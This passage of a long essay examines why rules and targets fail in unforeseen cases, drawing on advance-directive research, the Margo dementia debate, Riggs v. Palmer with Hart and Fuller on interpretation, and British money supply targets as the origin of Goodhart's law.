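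Thinking harder may not help. In *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, researchers made some seriously ill hospital patients answer quickly and encouraged others to deliberate, and the two groups made similar choices. The quick answers may already have been sound. But if a patient has no settled wish, like Wittgenstein's speaker, who had never considered dice, deliberation has nothing to uncover. Whoever designs the form then helps to decide what she wants. This is true even if no box is ticked in advance, because one option has to be listed first, and people tend to pick the first option.

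### From the patient to the bedside

A patient who knows what she wants still has to put it in writing. Schneider asked people who had living wills what the documents said, and the most common answer was only "It says I don't want to be a vegetable." Early forms used similarly general phrases, which doctors found hard to apply. Later forms listed illnesses and treatments in such detail that patients had to answer more questions than they could understand. Some reformers then proposed that patients describe their values so that others could work out what they would want, but this brought back the general phrases. Legislators also have to choose between general wording and exact rules, but they have courts to interpret what they write.

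Doctors could help, but often do so badly. When Tulsky and his colleagues recorded experienced doctors discussing advance directives with patients, the median conversation lasted 5.6 minutes, and the doctor did most of the talking. The doctors asked what patients would want if they became "very, very sick", and dwelt on cases that were either hopeless or easily treatable, although most real decisions fall between the two.

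The finished document can then go missing. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a review of the hospital charts of 182 patients who had completed a living will before admission. Only 26% of the charts recorded the living will accurately, and 16% contained the form. Fagerlin and Schneider considered this the easiest of the five problems to fix, but did not think fixing it would be worthwhile.

Finally, someone has to apply the living will, usually with a relative's help. Researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient what she wants, so they test relatives on imaginary cases. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), an earlier review by Shalowitz and his co-authors, combined 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in various scenarios and their surrogates independently guessed the answers. In one scenario, a stroke had left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe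 without a machine. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have assigned.

In *Advance directives as acts of communication*, Ditto and colleagues (2001) ran a randomised trial to test whether living wills help surrogates predict what elderly patients want. Most of the surrogates were the patients' spouses or children. Some saw a living will that the patient had just completed, which covered either specific illnesses and treatments or the patient's values. Some also discussed it with the patient immediately before guessing. Surrogates who had seen no living will were right about 70% of the time, and none of the other groups did significantly better.

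*Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* (Smucker, Houts and colleagues, 2000) reports that assuming each patient wanted what most patients wanted would have predicted their choices as well as their surrogates did. This suggests that even a longtime spouse may know little more about a patient's wishes on life support than a survey of other patients would show.

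In a related study that Fagerlin and Schneider report, emergency doctors who had never met the patients predicted their wishes better with a living will than without one, although the patients' own doctors did not. So a living will may be most useful to a patient who arrives at hospital alone. Other studies of relatives are discouraging, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one from 1994 in which surrogates who had previously discussed the patient's preferences predicted them significantly more accurately.

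Even a clear living will may have no effect if nobody thinks it applies yet. Fagerlin and Schneider describe research in which doctors and families treated advance directives as irrelevant until a patient was "absolutely, hopelessly ill", by which time more treatment looked pointless anyway. Doctors often cannot tell that a patient is dying. On the day before they died, patients with heart failure typically had an estimated 50% chance of living another six months.

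The 2020 trial of pre-ticked forms is only weak evidence that living wills make little difference to treatment. The ticks changed patients' choices but not their time out of hospital, their admissions to intensive care or where they died. However, nearly half the patients never returned a valid form. Including those patients, 34% of people given the form with comfort pre-ticked chose comfort, against 22% of those given the form with life extension pre-ticked. Even if doctors had followed every form exactly, that gap of 12 percentage points would have changed the average outcomes only slightly.

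### Conversations and their critics

The best evidence on the other side comes from a trial that Karen Detering and her colleagues published in 2010. They randomly assigned 309 patients aged 80 or over at a Melbourne hospital to usual care or to conversations with trained facilitators, who helped them think about their goals, name a surrogate, talk to their families and record their wishes. Within six months, 56 of the patients had died. Those caring for them knew and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 who had been offered conversations (86%), but only 8 of the 27 who had not (30%). Bereaved relatives in the conversation group also reported less stress, anxiety and depression.

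The difference is large, but it comes from one hospital and a small number of deaths. A case also counted as a failure if nobody had known the patient's wishes, even if she had received the treatment she wanted, so part of the difference reflects better record-keeping. Still, the result fits an exception that Fagerlin and Schneider had allowed for patients whose crisis is close and whose preferences are strong and specific. An 85-year-old in hospital is deciding about the next few months, so she has less to imagine than a healthy 50-year-old deciding about an illness she may never get.

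Other trials of such conversations, which clinicians call advance care planning, had less encouraging results. *Advance care planning in patients with advanced cancer* reports a trial with 1,117 patients at 23 hospitals in six European countries, in which offering the conversations did not improve patients' quality of life. In 2021 three American specialists, Sean Morrison, Diane Meier and Robert Arnold, argued that decades of research had failed to show that planning gets patients the care they want. They wanted clinicians to focus on helping patients and families with decisions as they arise.

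Defenders replied that many trials had measured the wrong things. The European trial, for example, mainly measured quality of life and symptoms, but a patient can get the care she asked for without feeling any better. Defenders also thought it mattered that families who had talked beforehand found the decisions easier to live with.

Recent evidence supports the critics on written instructions but is more favourable to conversations. Murali and colleagues concluded in 2025 that planning should prepare patients and families for decisions in the moment, because wishes recorded in advance are so changeable. A 2026 review, *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, cites a study in which patients' expressed wishes matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. Those patients could say what they wanted, so better prediction would not have helped them.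 Both sides also support naming a surrogate, which Fagerlin and Schneider recommended in 2004 and Detering's facilitators encouraged patients to do.

### Margo

Dementia raises a problem that better forms and better conversations cannot solve. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed it in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using the case of Margo, a real 54-year-old Alzheimer's patient whom a medical student had described. She enjoyed mysteries, though she seemed to jump around in them at random, and she painted much the same picture again and again. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while she was still well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she might get once she had Alzheimer's. He asked what her doctors should do if she then caught pneumonia.

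Dworkin thought they should let her die. He distinguished the pleasures people get from experiences, such as eating well or painting, from their convictions about what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still had the pleasures, but he thought she could no longer form or revise such convictions. He concluded that the convictions she had held while she was well still applied, and that treating her would override her only considered judgement on the matter.

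The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed with Dworkin in a 1995 article. She doubted that most people care as much as he supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape, and she pointed out that healthy people may know little about what living with dementia is like. She also questioned whether the earlier Margo should have authority over the later one, who has lost most of the memories and beliefs that connected them. The later Margo enjoys her life, and Dresser thought this should count for more than a document she no longer understands.

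Whether Margo's present happiness counts against her directive depends on whether the document was a forecast or a decision. If she predicted that she would be miserable, she was wrong, and the research on adaptation explains why. But she may have expected to be content and refused treatment anyway, because she did not want her life to end that way. Her happiness now would not then show that she had made a mistake. Dworkin's argument applies only in the second case, and the evidence from the pre-ticked forms suggests that many people who sign advance directives have not thought nearly so hard. If Margo refused treatment only because somebody had already ticked the box, her refusal would have little claim to override her wishes now, when she is enjoying her painting.

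Some people do think it through. Doctors can then know both the earlier and the later goal and still have to decide which to follow. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska has argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, not merely enjoy them, long after they lose the ability to plan their lives. If this is true of Margo, the later Margo has convictions of her own, and Dworkin's reason for following the earlier ones no longer applies.

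## A murderer who stood to inherit: Riggs v. Palmer

When an ordinary will takes effect, as with many living wills, nobody can ask its author what he meant. In August 1880 Francis Palmer, a farmer in New York State, signed a will that left small legacies to his two daughters, Mrs. Riggs and Mrs. Preston, and nearly everything else to his grandson Elmer, who lived with him. If Elmer inherited but died under age, unmarried and childless, the property would go to the daughters. Francis remarried in 1882 and showed signs of wanting to change the will. Elmer, who was sixteen and knew what he stood to inherit, poisoned his grandfather to secure the inheritance.

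A court convicted him of second-degree murder, and he served only four years, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*. He also claimed the farm. New York's statutes set out how a person could make, alter or revoke a will. Francis had made his will properly and never revoked it, and the statutes contained no exception for an heir who murdered the testator (the person who made the will).

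The daughters sued and at first lost. In *Preston v. Palmer* (1887), three judges of the New York Supreme Court remarked that the case might prompt legislators to disqualify such heirs, but held that judges could not do so. In 1889 the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, reversed the decision by five votes to two in *Riggs v. Palmer*.

Judge Robert Earl, writing for the majority, conceded that on a literal reading of the statutes, the property belonged to the murderer. But legislators had passed the statutes so that people could leave their property to those they chose, and Earl thought they could never have meant to benefit someone who killed the testator to make the will take effect. He borrowed a test from Bacon's Abridgment, an old digest of English law, in which the judge imagines asking the lawmaker whether he meant to include this case, and gives the answer that a reasonable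 and upright man would have given. Earl also cited a law in Bologna that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets, but did not apply to a barber who opened a patient's vein there.

Earl also made an argument that did not depend on what the legislators had in mind. He held that nobody may profit from his own wrong, and that this maxim of the common law, the law that judges have built up through their decisions, limits every statute and contract. Three years earlier, the US Supreme Court had refused to let a murderer collect on his victim's life insurance. Earl denied that he was adding to Elmer's punishment. He reasoned that the court was taking nothing Elmer already owned, since Elmer might have died before his grandfather or been cut out of the will.

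Judge John Clinton Gray dissented, and Judge George Danforth joined him. Gray sympathised with the daughters and accepted that Francis would presumably have changed his will had he known what Elmer was planning. But the statute let people revoke or alter a will only in the ways it listed, and an intention to revoke was not one of them. Gray cited an 1854 case in which a man of 89 wanted to leave more to his daughter. His son, who had the will and stood to lose by the change, refused to hand it over, and the father died without changing it. The judge in that case still upheld the will.

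Gray thought fairness was a reason for legislators to pass a new law, but judges had to apply the existing one until they did. He also argued that giving the farm to the daughters would mean writing a new will for a dead man, who might not have chosen them. And since the state had already punished Elmer, Gray thought judges had no authority to punish him further by taking away the farm.

Gray's worry about the daughters is weaker than it sounds, since Francis had named them as next in line if Elmer died young. Earl's account of the legislators has a problem too. New York's legislators knew that French law barred killers from inheriting but had not copied the rule. Gray concluded that the courts had no power to bar killers from inheriting. Earl replied that the legislators must have thought the common-law maxims were enough. Yet he had also argued that they would have provided for the case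 if it had occurred to them, which implies that it had not.

### Clear words and a missing exception

The judges in *Riggs* agreed on what the words meant. Francis had left a will that named his grandson Elmer, and nobody had revoked it. The cake decorator in Little Rock went wrong because he could take the order in two ways, whereas the statute on wills was clear. But its general words covered a case for which its makers would presumably have made an exception as soon as they heard of it.

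Aristotle described this problem in *The Nicomachean Ethics* in the fourth century BC. He argued that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is always right. The lawgiver therefore provides for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes give the wrong result. Aristotle attributed the difficulty to how much human affairs vary, not to a fault in the law or the lawgiver. His remedy for exceptional cases was equity, which means correcting the law by deciding as the lawgiver would have if he had been present and known the facts. He compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone. Earl quoted a Latin version of Aristotle's definition of equity.

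Aristotle also called a person equitable if he tends to take less than his share even when the law is on his side. Elmer instead claimed his full inheritance under the will.

Asking what the absent lawmaker would have said works well in Elmer's case. It is hard to imagine a legislator hesitating over whether a boy should inherit from the man he had poisoned. The legislator may never have considered murderous heirs, just as Francis never thought of adding "unless he kills me", but the answer follows from things he already cared about. Aristotle's remedy works only if the lawmaker has such a wish, even an unstated one.

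### What the lawmaker has not decided

Sometimes he has no such wish. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that people who make general rules for the future have two handicaps "because we are men, not gods". One is ignorance of fact, which was also Merton's first source of surprise. Lawmakers cannot know every combination of circumstances that will arise. The other is indeterminacy of aim.

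Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took it from a 1931 American case in which the Supreme Court held that an aeroplane was not a vehicle under a law against moving stolen vehicles between states. Suppose a town council makes Hart's rule with cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, having decided that peace and quiet in the park matters more than letting them in. Then a child arrives in an electric toy car.

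The councillors may disagree about whether to let the child in, and they can't settle it by recalling what they wanted when they made the rule, because they had never weighed a small loss of peace against a child's pleasure. If someone asks them now, they will have to choose, and Hart pointed out that this choice makes their original aim more definite than it was. The seriously ill patients did much the same when they formed a preference while filling in an advance directive. Whoever asks the councillors may influence their answer by calling the thing a toy or a motor vehicle.

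Hart thought our aim was unsettled because we had not anticipated the case. If he is right, premises 1 and 3 of the argument are more closely connected than they look, because failing to foresee a case leaves part of the aim undecided.

The words in a rule can also be unclear. A car is certainly a vehicle, but roller skates may or may not be. Hart called this open texture, meaning that any general term, however well it works in ordinary cases, becomes uncertain in some unusual ones. The council could reduce the uncertainty by defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. That would settle the case of the toy car, but it would also ban motorised wheelchairs. Hart objected that rigid definitions like this settle future questions "in advance, but also in the dark".

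Hart still thought rules were useful. A rule against killing works well because very little outweighs a human life, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. For other rules, such as which side of the road to drive on or the formalities for transferring property, it matters much more that everyone does the same thing than which option lawmakers choose. The formalities for wills are similar, which supports Gray's argument, since they do little good if judges can waive them whenever they feel sure what the dead person wanted. But few testators would want their murderers to inherit, so waiving the formalities was unusually safe in this case.

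### Reading a rule by its purpose

Hart had already used the park example in a 1957 lecture at Harvard, where he said that a word like "vehicle" must have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that judges read rules by their purpose even in the easy cases. We know without thinking that the rule excludes a noisy car, but only because the car would have to go whether the rule was meant to protect quiet or people out for a stroll. Fuller asked what Hart would say about local patriots who wanted to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it isn't obvious that the rule should keep it out.

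Fuller also imagined a law that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who had fallen asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but had not fallen asleep yet. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would be failing in his duty to the law.

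Most people would want to release the passenger. Fining the other man is harder to defend, because he could have read the law and concluded that he was safe as long as he stayed awake. A judge who widens a criminal law may punish people who had no warning, a risk that doesn't arise when a judge narrows one. Fuller treats the two decisions alike in his argument despite this difference.

Purpose does not settle every case either. The electric toy car is nearly silent, so the councillors can let it in if they wanted quiet, but perhaps should not if they wanted to stop people from being knocked over. Someone has to decide how much each purpose counts, and Hart said that decision had not been made.

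In *Riggs*, Gray also appealed to purpose. He assumed that legislators had made the rules on revoking wills strict to protect an important act. Earl looked to the broader purpose of carrying out people's final wishes. Both purposes are real, and they usually support the same result, because following a properly made will is usually the best way to carry out someone's wishes. Elmer's crime brought the two purposes into conflict, and the judges had to choose between them.

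Schauer distinguishes the purpose a reasonable person would see in a law from whatever its drafters had in mind. This distinction makes Fuller's position easier to defend against Hart, because a judge can look for a sensible purpose even if no legislator ever had a settled wish about the case. But the judge is then no longer simply applying what the lawmakers wanted.

### How people judge a broken rule

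Researchers have run experiments to test whether a rule's text or its purpose matters more to people when they judge whether someone has broken the rule. This requires cases where the two conflict. Suppose a family bans shoes in the house to keep the floors clean. A guest who puts on a brand-new pair indoors violates the text, even though the floors stay clean. Another guest might walk in barefoot from a muddy garden, which complies with the text but dirties the floors.

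In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) tested the views of Hart and Fuller. They found that both a rule's text and its purpose influenced people's judgements, but text had more influence overall. A rule's moral purpose affected judgements when the conditions encouraged a spontaneous answer, whereas people kept more closely to the words when the conditions encouraged analysis.

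A later, larger project produced similar results. Ivar Hannikainen, Kevin Tobia and their collaborators recruited more than 5,000 people in 15 countries (Georgetown Law, *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?*, 2023). Participants generally relied on a rule's letter over its spirit, though how strongly they did so varied a good deal between countries. Legal experts kept closer to the text than laypeople did, and were better at setting aside their moral view of what someone had done.

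The researchers also had pairs of people play a game in which they could not communicate but had an incentive to give matching answers. The incentive made them stick more closely to the literal meaning. The need to coordinate could plausibly explain why people rely on the text, since two strangers can both see a rule's words but can't be sure what purpose the other will read into it.

These findings support Gray less than they seem to, because participants judged whether someone had broken a rule, not what a court should do about it. A person can think the truck on its pedestal breaks the park rule and still want the council to leave it there. Earl agreed with Gray about the literal meaning of the statute but ruled the other way.

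The experiments on choice are a reason not to assume that Earl's written explanation fully accounts for his motives. William Meyer, who published a book on the case in 2024, suggests that moral outrage drove the majority, because Elmer had received such a light sentence and now stood to profit from his crime. Outrage and the purpose of the statute supported the same result, so we cannot tell from the decision alone which one moved the judges.

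### Who works out the details, and when

Lawmakers who know they will miss some cases can choose between an exact rule and a general standard. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) compared them mainly by who works out what the law requires, and when. With a rule, lawmakers do most of this work before anyone acts. With a standard, drivers work it out as they go, and a court does so again after an accident. Rules therefore usually take more work to create than standards, but less to follow and apply.

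Suppose an exact rule costs $50,000 to research and draft, and a standard costs $5,000. Each time someone has to find out what the law requires, it costs $10 under the rule and $100 under the standard.

| Times someone has to find out | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **20** | $50,200 | $7,000 |
| **500** | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| **10,000** | $150,000 | $1,005,000 |

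So exact rules make most sense for things that people do constantly, such as driving. Few heirs murder the person they will inherit from, so on these grounds legislators could reasonably leave the problem to judges until it arose. Kaplow noted that rules also make people more likely to comply if they can easily find out beforehand what the law requires. He also distinguished when a law's requirements are decided from how detailed they are. Both rules and standards can be crude or detailed, so a rule that covers too much may only need more detail, such as exceptions.

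But lawmakers can add exceptions only for cases they have thought of. A council might learn from research how fast cars can safely take a bend, but Hart's councillors could not have learned that way how much they cared about toy cars. This is one reason to leave some questions open even when there is plenty of money for research.

Hart described a compromise that many legislatures use. They require an industry to provide safe systems of work, for example, and then have a specialist body study the industry and write detailed regulations. The body can hear from the people affected before it decides, and firms learn what they have to do before anyone penalises them. A court decision can have a similar effect. Once a court has decided what counts as reasonable care at a level crossing, later drivers have something close to a rule to follow.

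### The price of leaving it to judges

The daughters got the farm, which is the result almost anyone would want, but it would have been hard to predict. All three judges who heard the 1887 appeal ruled for Elmer, as did two of the seven on the Court of Appeals. The ten appellate judges thus split five to five on the same statute and facts, and the daughters won because their five were a majority of the higher court.

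The uncertainty is no great injustice to Elmer, who could complain only that he had relied on the statute when he planned the murder. But other people depend on wills too, including widows, creditors and anyone who buys land from an heir, and they need to know who owns what without waiting seven years for a court to decide. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts, most American courts at first rejected *Riggs* because they thought the judges had taken over the legislature's work.

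Many state legislatures later adopted the remedy Gray and the 1887 court had pointed to, passing "slayer statutes" that bar killers from inheriting. Such a statute gives people notice, and voters can remove the legislators who drafted it. But it would have come too late for the Palmer daughters, and legislators can miss exceptions too.

Earl's maxim also needed interpreting. Long after *Riggs*, Judge Ciparick of the same court considered whether it also disinherits the killer's relatives when the victim's will names them. She concluded that it did not on the facts of that case. Asking an imaginary lawmaker helps much less here than it did with Elmer, because a reasonable and upright legislator could decide either way. The relatives may be entirely innocent, but a killer might also be glad to see his family get the money.

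## British money supply targets and the origin of Goodhart's law

The British officials who began using the money supply to guide policy in the 1970s broadly agreed that they wanted to keep inflation down, whereas the judges in *Riggs* disagreed about what lawmakers had wanted. The officials found it much harder to foresee how the money supply would behave once policy depended on it, so the episode mainly tests premise 3. Goodhart's law also got its name from this episode, though it supports a narrower claim than the one people now quote.

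### Why target money

A central bank influences prices by setting a short-term interest rate, but prices take a year or more to respond fully, so officials look for a measure that moves sooner. In the 1960s the monetarists, a group of economists led by Milton Friedman, proposed using the quantity of money.

Suppose people and firms want to hold money worth a third of what they spend in a year. If they spend £60 billion, they hold £20 billion. If the money stock then grows by 10%, to £22 billion, they start spending the excess. One person's spending is another's income, so the extra money doesn't disappear, and spending rises until it reaches £66 billion a year, when £22 billion is the amount they want to hold. If the country can produce only 3% more goods, prices have to rise by almost 7%. If money had grown by 5% instead, prices would have risen by about 2%.

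In reality the share varies, because people hold less cash when they can earn more interest elsewhere. Economists therefore estimate a demand-for-money function, an equation that predicts how much money people will hold given their incomes and interest rates. If the equation is reliable, officials can use it to calculate how fast the money supply should grow to produce the total spending they want. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was already using such calculations in the late 1960s to cap credit in countries that borrowed from it, including Britain.

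Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968. He recalls in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) that he was effectively the only person there who knew much about the monetarists' arguments. The Bank asked him to find out whether the British demand for money was predictable, and he and Andrew Crockett reported in the Bank's *The importance of money* (1970) that it was. The demand relation looked quite stable for both narrow money (M1, cash plus deposits that customers can withdraw on demand) and broad money (M3, which adds savings deposits).

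The Bank preferred to watch M3. Goodhart and Needham (2018) explain in *Historical reasons for the focus on broad monetary aggregates* that British banks let customers pay bills from savings accounts, which blurred the line between the two measures. Officials could also trace the growth of M3 to its sources, such as government borrowing and bank lending.

### The reform of 1971

Since 1939 the authorities had controlled bank credit more or less continuously, often with ceilings on lending. The main London banks also ran a cartel that fixed the interest they paid on deposits and charged on loans. In May 1971 the Bank published *Competition and Credit Control*, a plan to abolish the ceilings and the cartel. Banks would compete, and the Bank would restrain credit mainly through interest rates. The Bank used Goodhart's equation as part of its case, since ceilings seemed unnecessary if people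 predictably held less money when interest rates rose.

The equation broke down within a couple of years. In one half-year of 1973, M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30%, far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart attributed much of this to the new competition among banks, which were bidding for large deposits while keeping their lending rates low to attract borrowers. At times a company could earn more on a deposit than it paid on a loan, so it could profit by borrowing money and depositing it, a practice officials called the merry-go-round. A company that borrowed £1 million at 10% and deposited it at 10.5% made £5,000 a year, and M3 rose by £1 million although nobody had bought anything.

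One of the reform's controls made matters worse. The Bank could order banks to place "special deposits" with it. This was supposed to reduce the funds they could lend, but banks that were short of funds bid harder for deposits.

Goodhart and Crockett could not have found this effect in their data, because the cartel kept the gap between lending and deposit rates constant for the whole period they studied. No statistical method can measure the effect of something that never changes. The relation they found was real, but it depended on the cartel, which the reform abolished.

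Officials had foreseen some of the trouble. Goodhart (2014) went back to the Bank's files for *Competition and Credit Control*. In 1969 he and two colleagues had written papers arguing that the Bank would still need some power to stop banks from bidding against one another for funds once ceilings and the cartel were gone. Early in 1971 he also advised watching M1, because savers would move their money around after the reform and make M3 misleading. The paper the Bank then sent to the Treasury toned down the advice about M1 and left out the power to limit bidding. Goodhart maintains that everything in it was accurate, but says it was drafted to calm the Treasury's fears. He thinks some officials were so keen to be rid of ceilings that they were prepared to take the risk, which is close to what Merton meant by the immediacy of interest.

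Goodhart says nobody foresaw that banks would squeeze their own margins so far. By late 1973 the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, wanted slower money growth without higher interest rates. Goodhart proposed penalising banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. A colleague named the scheme the "corset" because it would hide the flab without removing it. M3 growth then slowed sharply.

### A footnote in Sydney

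In 1975 the Reserve Bank of Australia invited Goodhart to a conference in Sydney. His paper there, Goodhart (1975), *Problems of monetary management*, dealt with the British experience. In a footnote he offered a "law" that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

Goodhart had noticed that the M1 equation still worked in Britain while the M3 equation had failed. In other developed countries, the relation that broke down most badly was usually the one for the measure the central bank had chosen to follow. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, he describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. His version in *Whither Now?* is blunter than the original, with "will collapse" in place of "will tend to collapse".

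Goodhart's remark was about officials no longer being able to use M3 to work out what was happening to spending, even though it remained an accurate count of deposits. This did not require anyone to cheat. A company treasurer on the merry-go-round broke no rule and need not have known that anyone at the Bank was watching M3. The familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, covers many situations that Goodhart did not have in mind.

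It is also unclear how much control contributed to the collapse. Britain had no published money target until 1976, and the M3 equation failed mainly because the cartel ended. Oil prices, property prices and interest rates also swung sharply in 1973 and 1974, which would have made any equation less reliable. Selection may explain part of the pattern abroad. Central banks tended to choose the measure with the best record, and the best of several records usually owes something to luck, so the chosen measure would probably have performed worse afterwards even if they had never acted on it.

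British monetarists drew the opposite lesson. M3 had surged before inflation climbed to a peak of over 25% in 1975, so they believed broad money had been a reliable warning sign. Goodhart still thinks much of the extra M3 was artificial, but he accepts that policy was too loose. He leaves open how much of the inflation came from money and how much from oil prices and a policy of linking wages to prices.

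### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas gave a more general explanation of why such relations fail. People's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect. A relation observed under one policy may therefore change under another, so economists cannot safely use it to predict the new policy's effects.

Suppose that wages are fixed a year ahead, so firms hire more people when prices rise faster than expected. Unemployment is 6% when inflation is what people expected, and one percentage point lower for each point that inflation is above that. For many years inflation has averaged 2%, and people expect 2%. An economist looking at the records sees unemployment of 8% in years with no inflation and 4% in years with 4% inflation. He concludes that unemployment equals 8% minus the inflation rate, which fits every year.

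The government now decides to hold inflation at 5%, because his equation promises unemployment of only 3%.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment the equation predicts | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old policy, a low year** | 2% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| **Old policy, a high year** | 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| **New policy, first year** | 2% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| **New policy, once people expect it** | 5% | 5% | 3% | 6% |

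The policy works for a year. Then workers and firms allow for 5% inflation when they agree wages, and unemployment returns to 6%. Nobody has cheated here either. Firms still respond to surprises exactly as they did before, but the new policy no longer surprises them.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, considers the law slightly more pessimistic than the critique, since Lucas offered a remedy. Economists can try to model how people will react to a policy instead of relying on the pattern that an earlier policy produced. In the example, someone who knew that only surprises mattered would have predicted the return to 6%. The remedy is harder to use in practice, because in 1971 the Bank would have had to know how banks would compete on interest rates after decades of not doing so.

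### The plan of 1980

Denis Healey, the Labour Chancellor, announced Britain's first money supply targets in 1976, when the pound was falling and the government was turning to the IMF for a loan. The targets soon applied to sterling M3, a measure of the money supply that excludes deposits in foreign currencies. Wood's *The Monetary Policy Decision Process in the United Kingdom* cites the Bank of England's published evidence of a stable demand for money as one reason for adopting targets.

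Hotson (2010), a junior economist at the Bank for most of the period, gives a different account in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*. He says officials knew from the start that they had no usable equation for broad money. They looked for a simple one in an internal note of 1977 and failed to find it. He calls the targets a "conceit intended to shackle the state's spending bureaucracies". Government borrowing contributed to growth in sterling M3, so a limit on sterling M3 put pressure on ministers to borrow less. If he is right, the targets of the 1980s could hardly have broken a reliable relation, because officials did not think they had one.

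Margaret Thatcher's government took the targets much further. In the 1980 Budget her Chancellor, Sir Geoffrey Howe, published the Medium-Term Financial Strategy, which set falling targets for several years ahead. The government said that controlling the money supply would bring inflation down over a period of years. Each target period ran from February to April of the following year. The last column of the table gives average retail price inflation for the calendar year in which the period began.

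| Target period | Range planned in 1980 | Range in force | Growth of sterling M3 | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1980–81** | 7–11% | 7–11% | about 19% | 18.0% |
| **1981–82** | 6–10% | 6–10% | about 13% | 11.9% |
| **1982–83** | 5–9% | 8–12% | about 11% | 8.6% |
| **1983–84** | 4–8% | 7–11% | about 10% | 4.6% |

The growth figures are approximate because statisticians kept revising them, and published versions differ by a point or two. Every year, money growth exceeded the range planned in 1980. In the last two years it came within the revised range, but only because the government had raised it. Inflation nevertheless fell by about three-quarters.

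Several things pushed sterling M3 up without adding much to spending. The government abolished exchange controls in 1979 and the corset in June 1980. Banks had avoided the corset's penalties by arranging loans that did not appear on their balance sheets, and much of this lending returned to the balance sheets once the penalties had gone. Banks also began competing with building societies for mortgage lending. High interest rates made savings deposits attractive and at first did little to discourage borrowing. Wood points out that higher rates may even increase bank lending for a few months, because firms borrow to pay the extra interest.

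Policy was meanwhile much tighter than the money figures indicated. The Bank's lending rate had reached a record 17% in November 1979. The pound rose, which made imports cheaper and exports harder to sell, and the country went into a deep recession. The government cut the rate in July 1980, although sterling M3 was overshooting its target, and again in November. Ministers conceded that the money supply had been a "wayward mistress". Following the target would have meant raising interest rates in the middle of the recession.

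This is good evidence that sterling M3 was a bad guide, but only mixed evidence for Goodhart's law. The corset fits the law well, because it put pressure on deposits and the banks found a way round it. But the government changed the rules on foreign exchange and mortgages for its own reasons, and the relation would probably have shifted even if nobody had targeted money. The monetarist Tim Congdon has argued that deregulation caused a single jump in people's demand for deposits, and that a broad money target would have worked well after 1985. In *A Post-Great Recession Mandate for the Bank of England*, a student essay sympathetic to Congdon's economics, Wade (2010) replies that nobody can test this and that such targets swing too much from year to year.

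The targets lost support gradually. According to *The long road to 1981*, senior Treasury and Bank officials had little faith in them by the time of the 1981 Budget. Howe's successor, Nigel Lawson, suspended the sterling M3 target in October 1985. He set one more, for 1986–87, and money growth exceeded that too. From 1987 he kept the pound close to the German mark instead. Other countries had similar trouble. Gerald Bouey, a former governor of the Bank of Canada, is supposed to have said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Argy, Brennan and Stevens found that most countries with money targets changed the measure they targeted, and that it was unclear how far the targets had helped to reduce inflation.

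### Targeting inflation itself

In September 1992 Britain had to abandon a fixed exchange rate, and the next month the government adopted an inflation target. Since 1997 the Bank has set interest rates independently to meet it, and since the end of 2003 the target has been a 2% annual rise in the consumer prices index. The Governor has to write to the Chancellor whenever inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target. No Governor had to do so for almost ten years after independence.

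This was not all due to the target. As Wade notes, inflation was already low when the government adopted it, and conditions in those years were unusually favourable. Inflation reached 5.2% in 2008 and again in 2011. The worst failure began in 2021, when the economy was reopening after the pandemic. That May the Bank forecast that inflation would peak at about 2.5%. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices, and averaged 7.3% over 2023. The Bank raised its interest rate from 0.1% to 5.25%, and inflation returned to 2% in May 2024. It had risen to 3.8% by the summer of 2025 and ended that year at 3.4%.

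The Bank missed its inflation target badly in 2022, but nobody seriously doubted that prices were rising about as fast as the index showed. The index is still a good measure of inflation after three decades as a target, which counts against the version of the law that covers every measure. Campbell had noticed that the American cost-of-living index held up in the same way. This is probably partly because a separate statistical office compiles the British index from prices in many shops, and neither the Bank nor the shopkeepers can easily move it without changing what people really pay. That protection depends on the office's independence. Argentina's government interfered with its statistical office from 2007, and the official inflation figures there were far too low for years.

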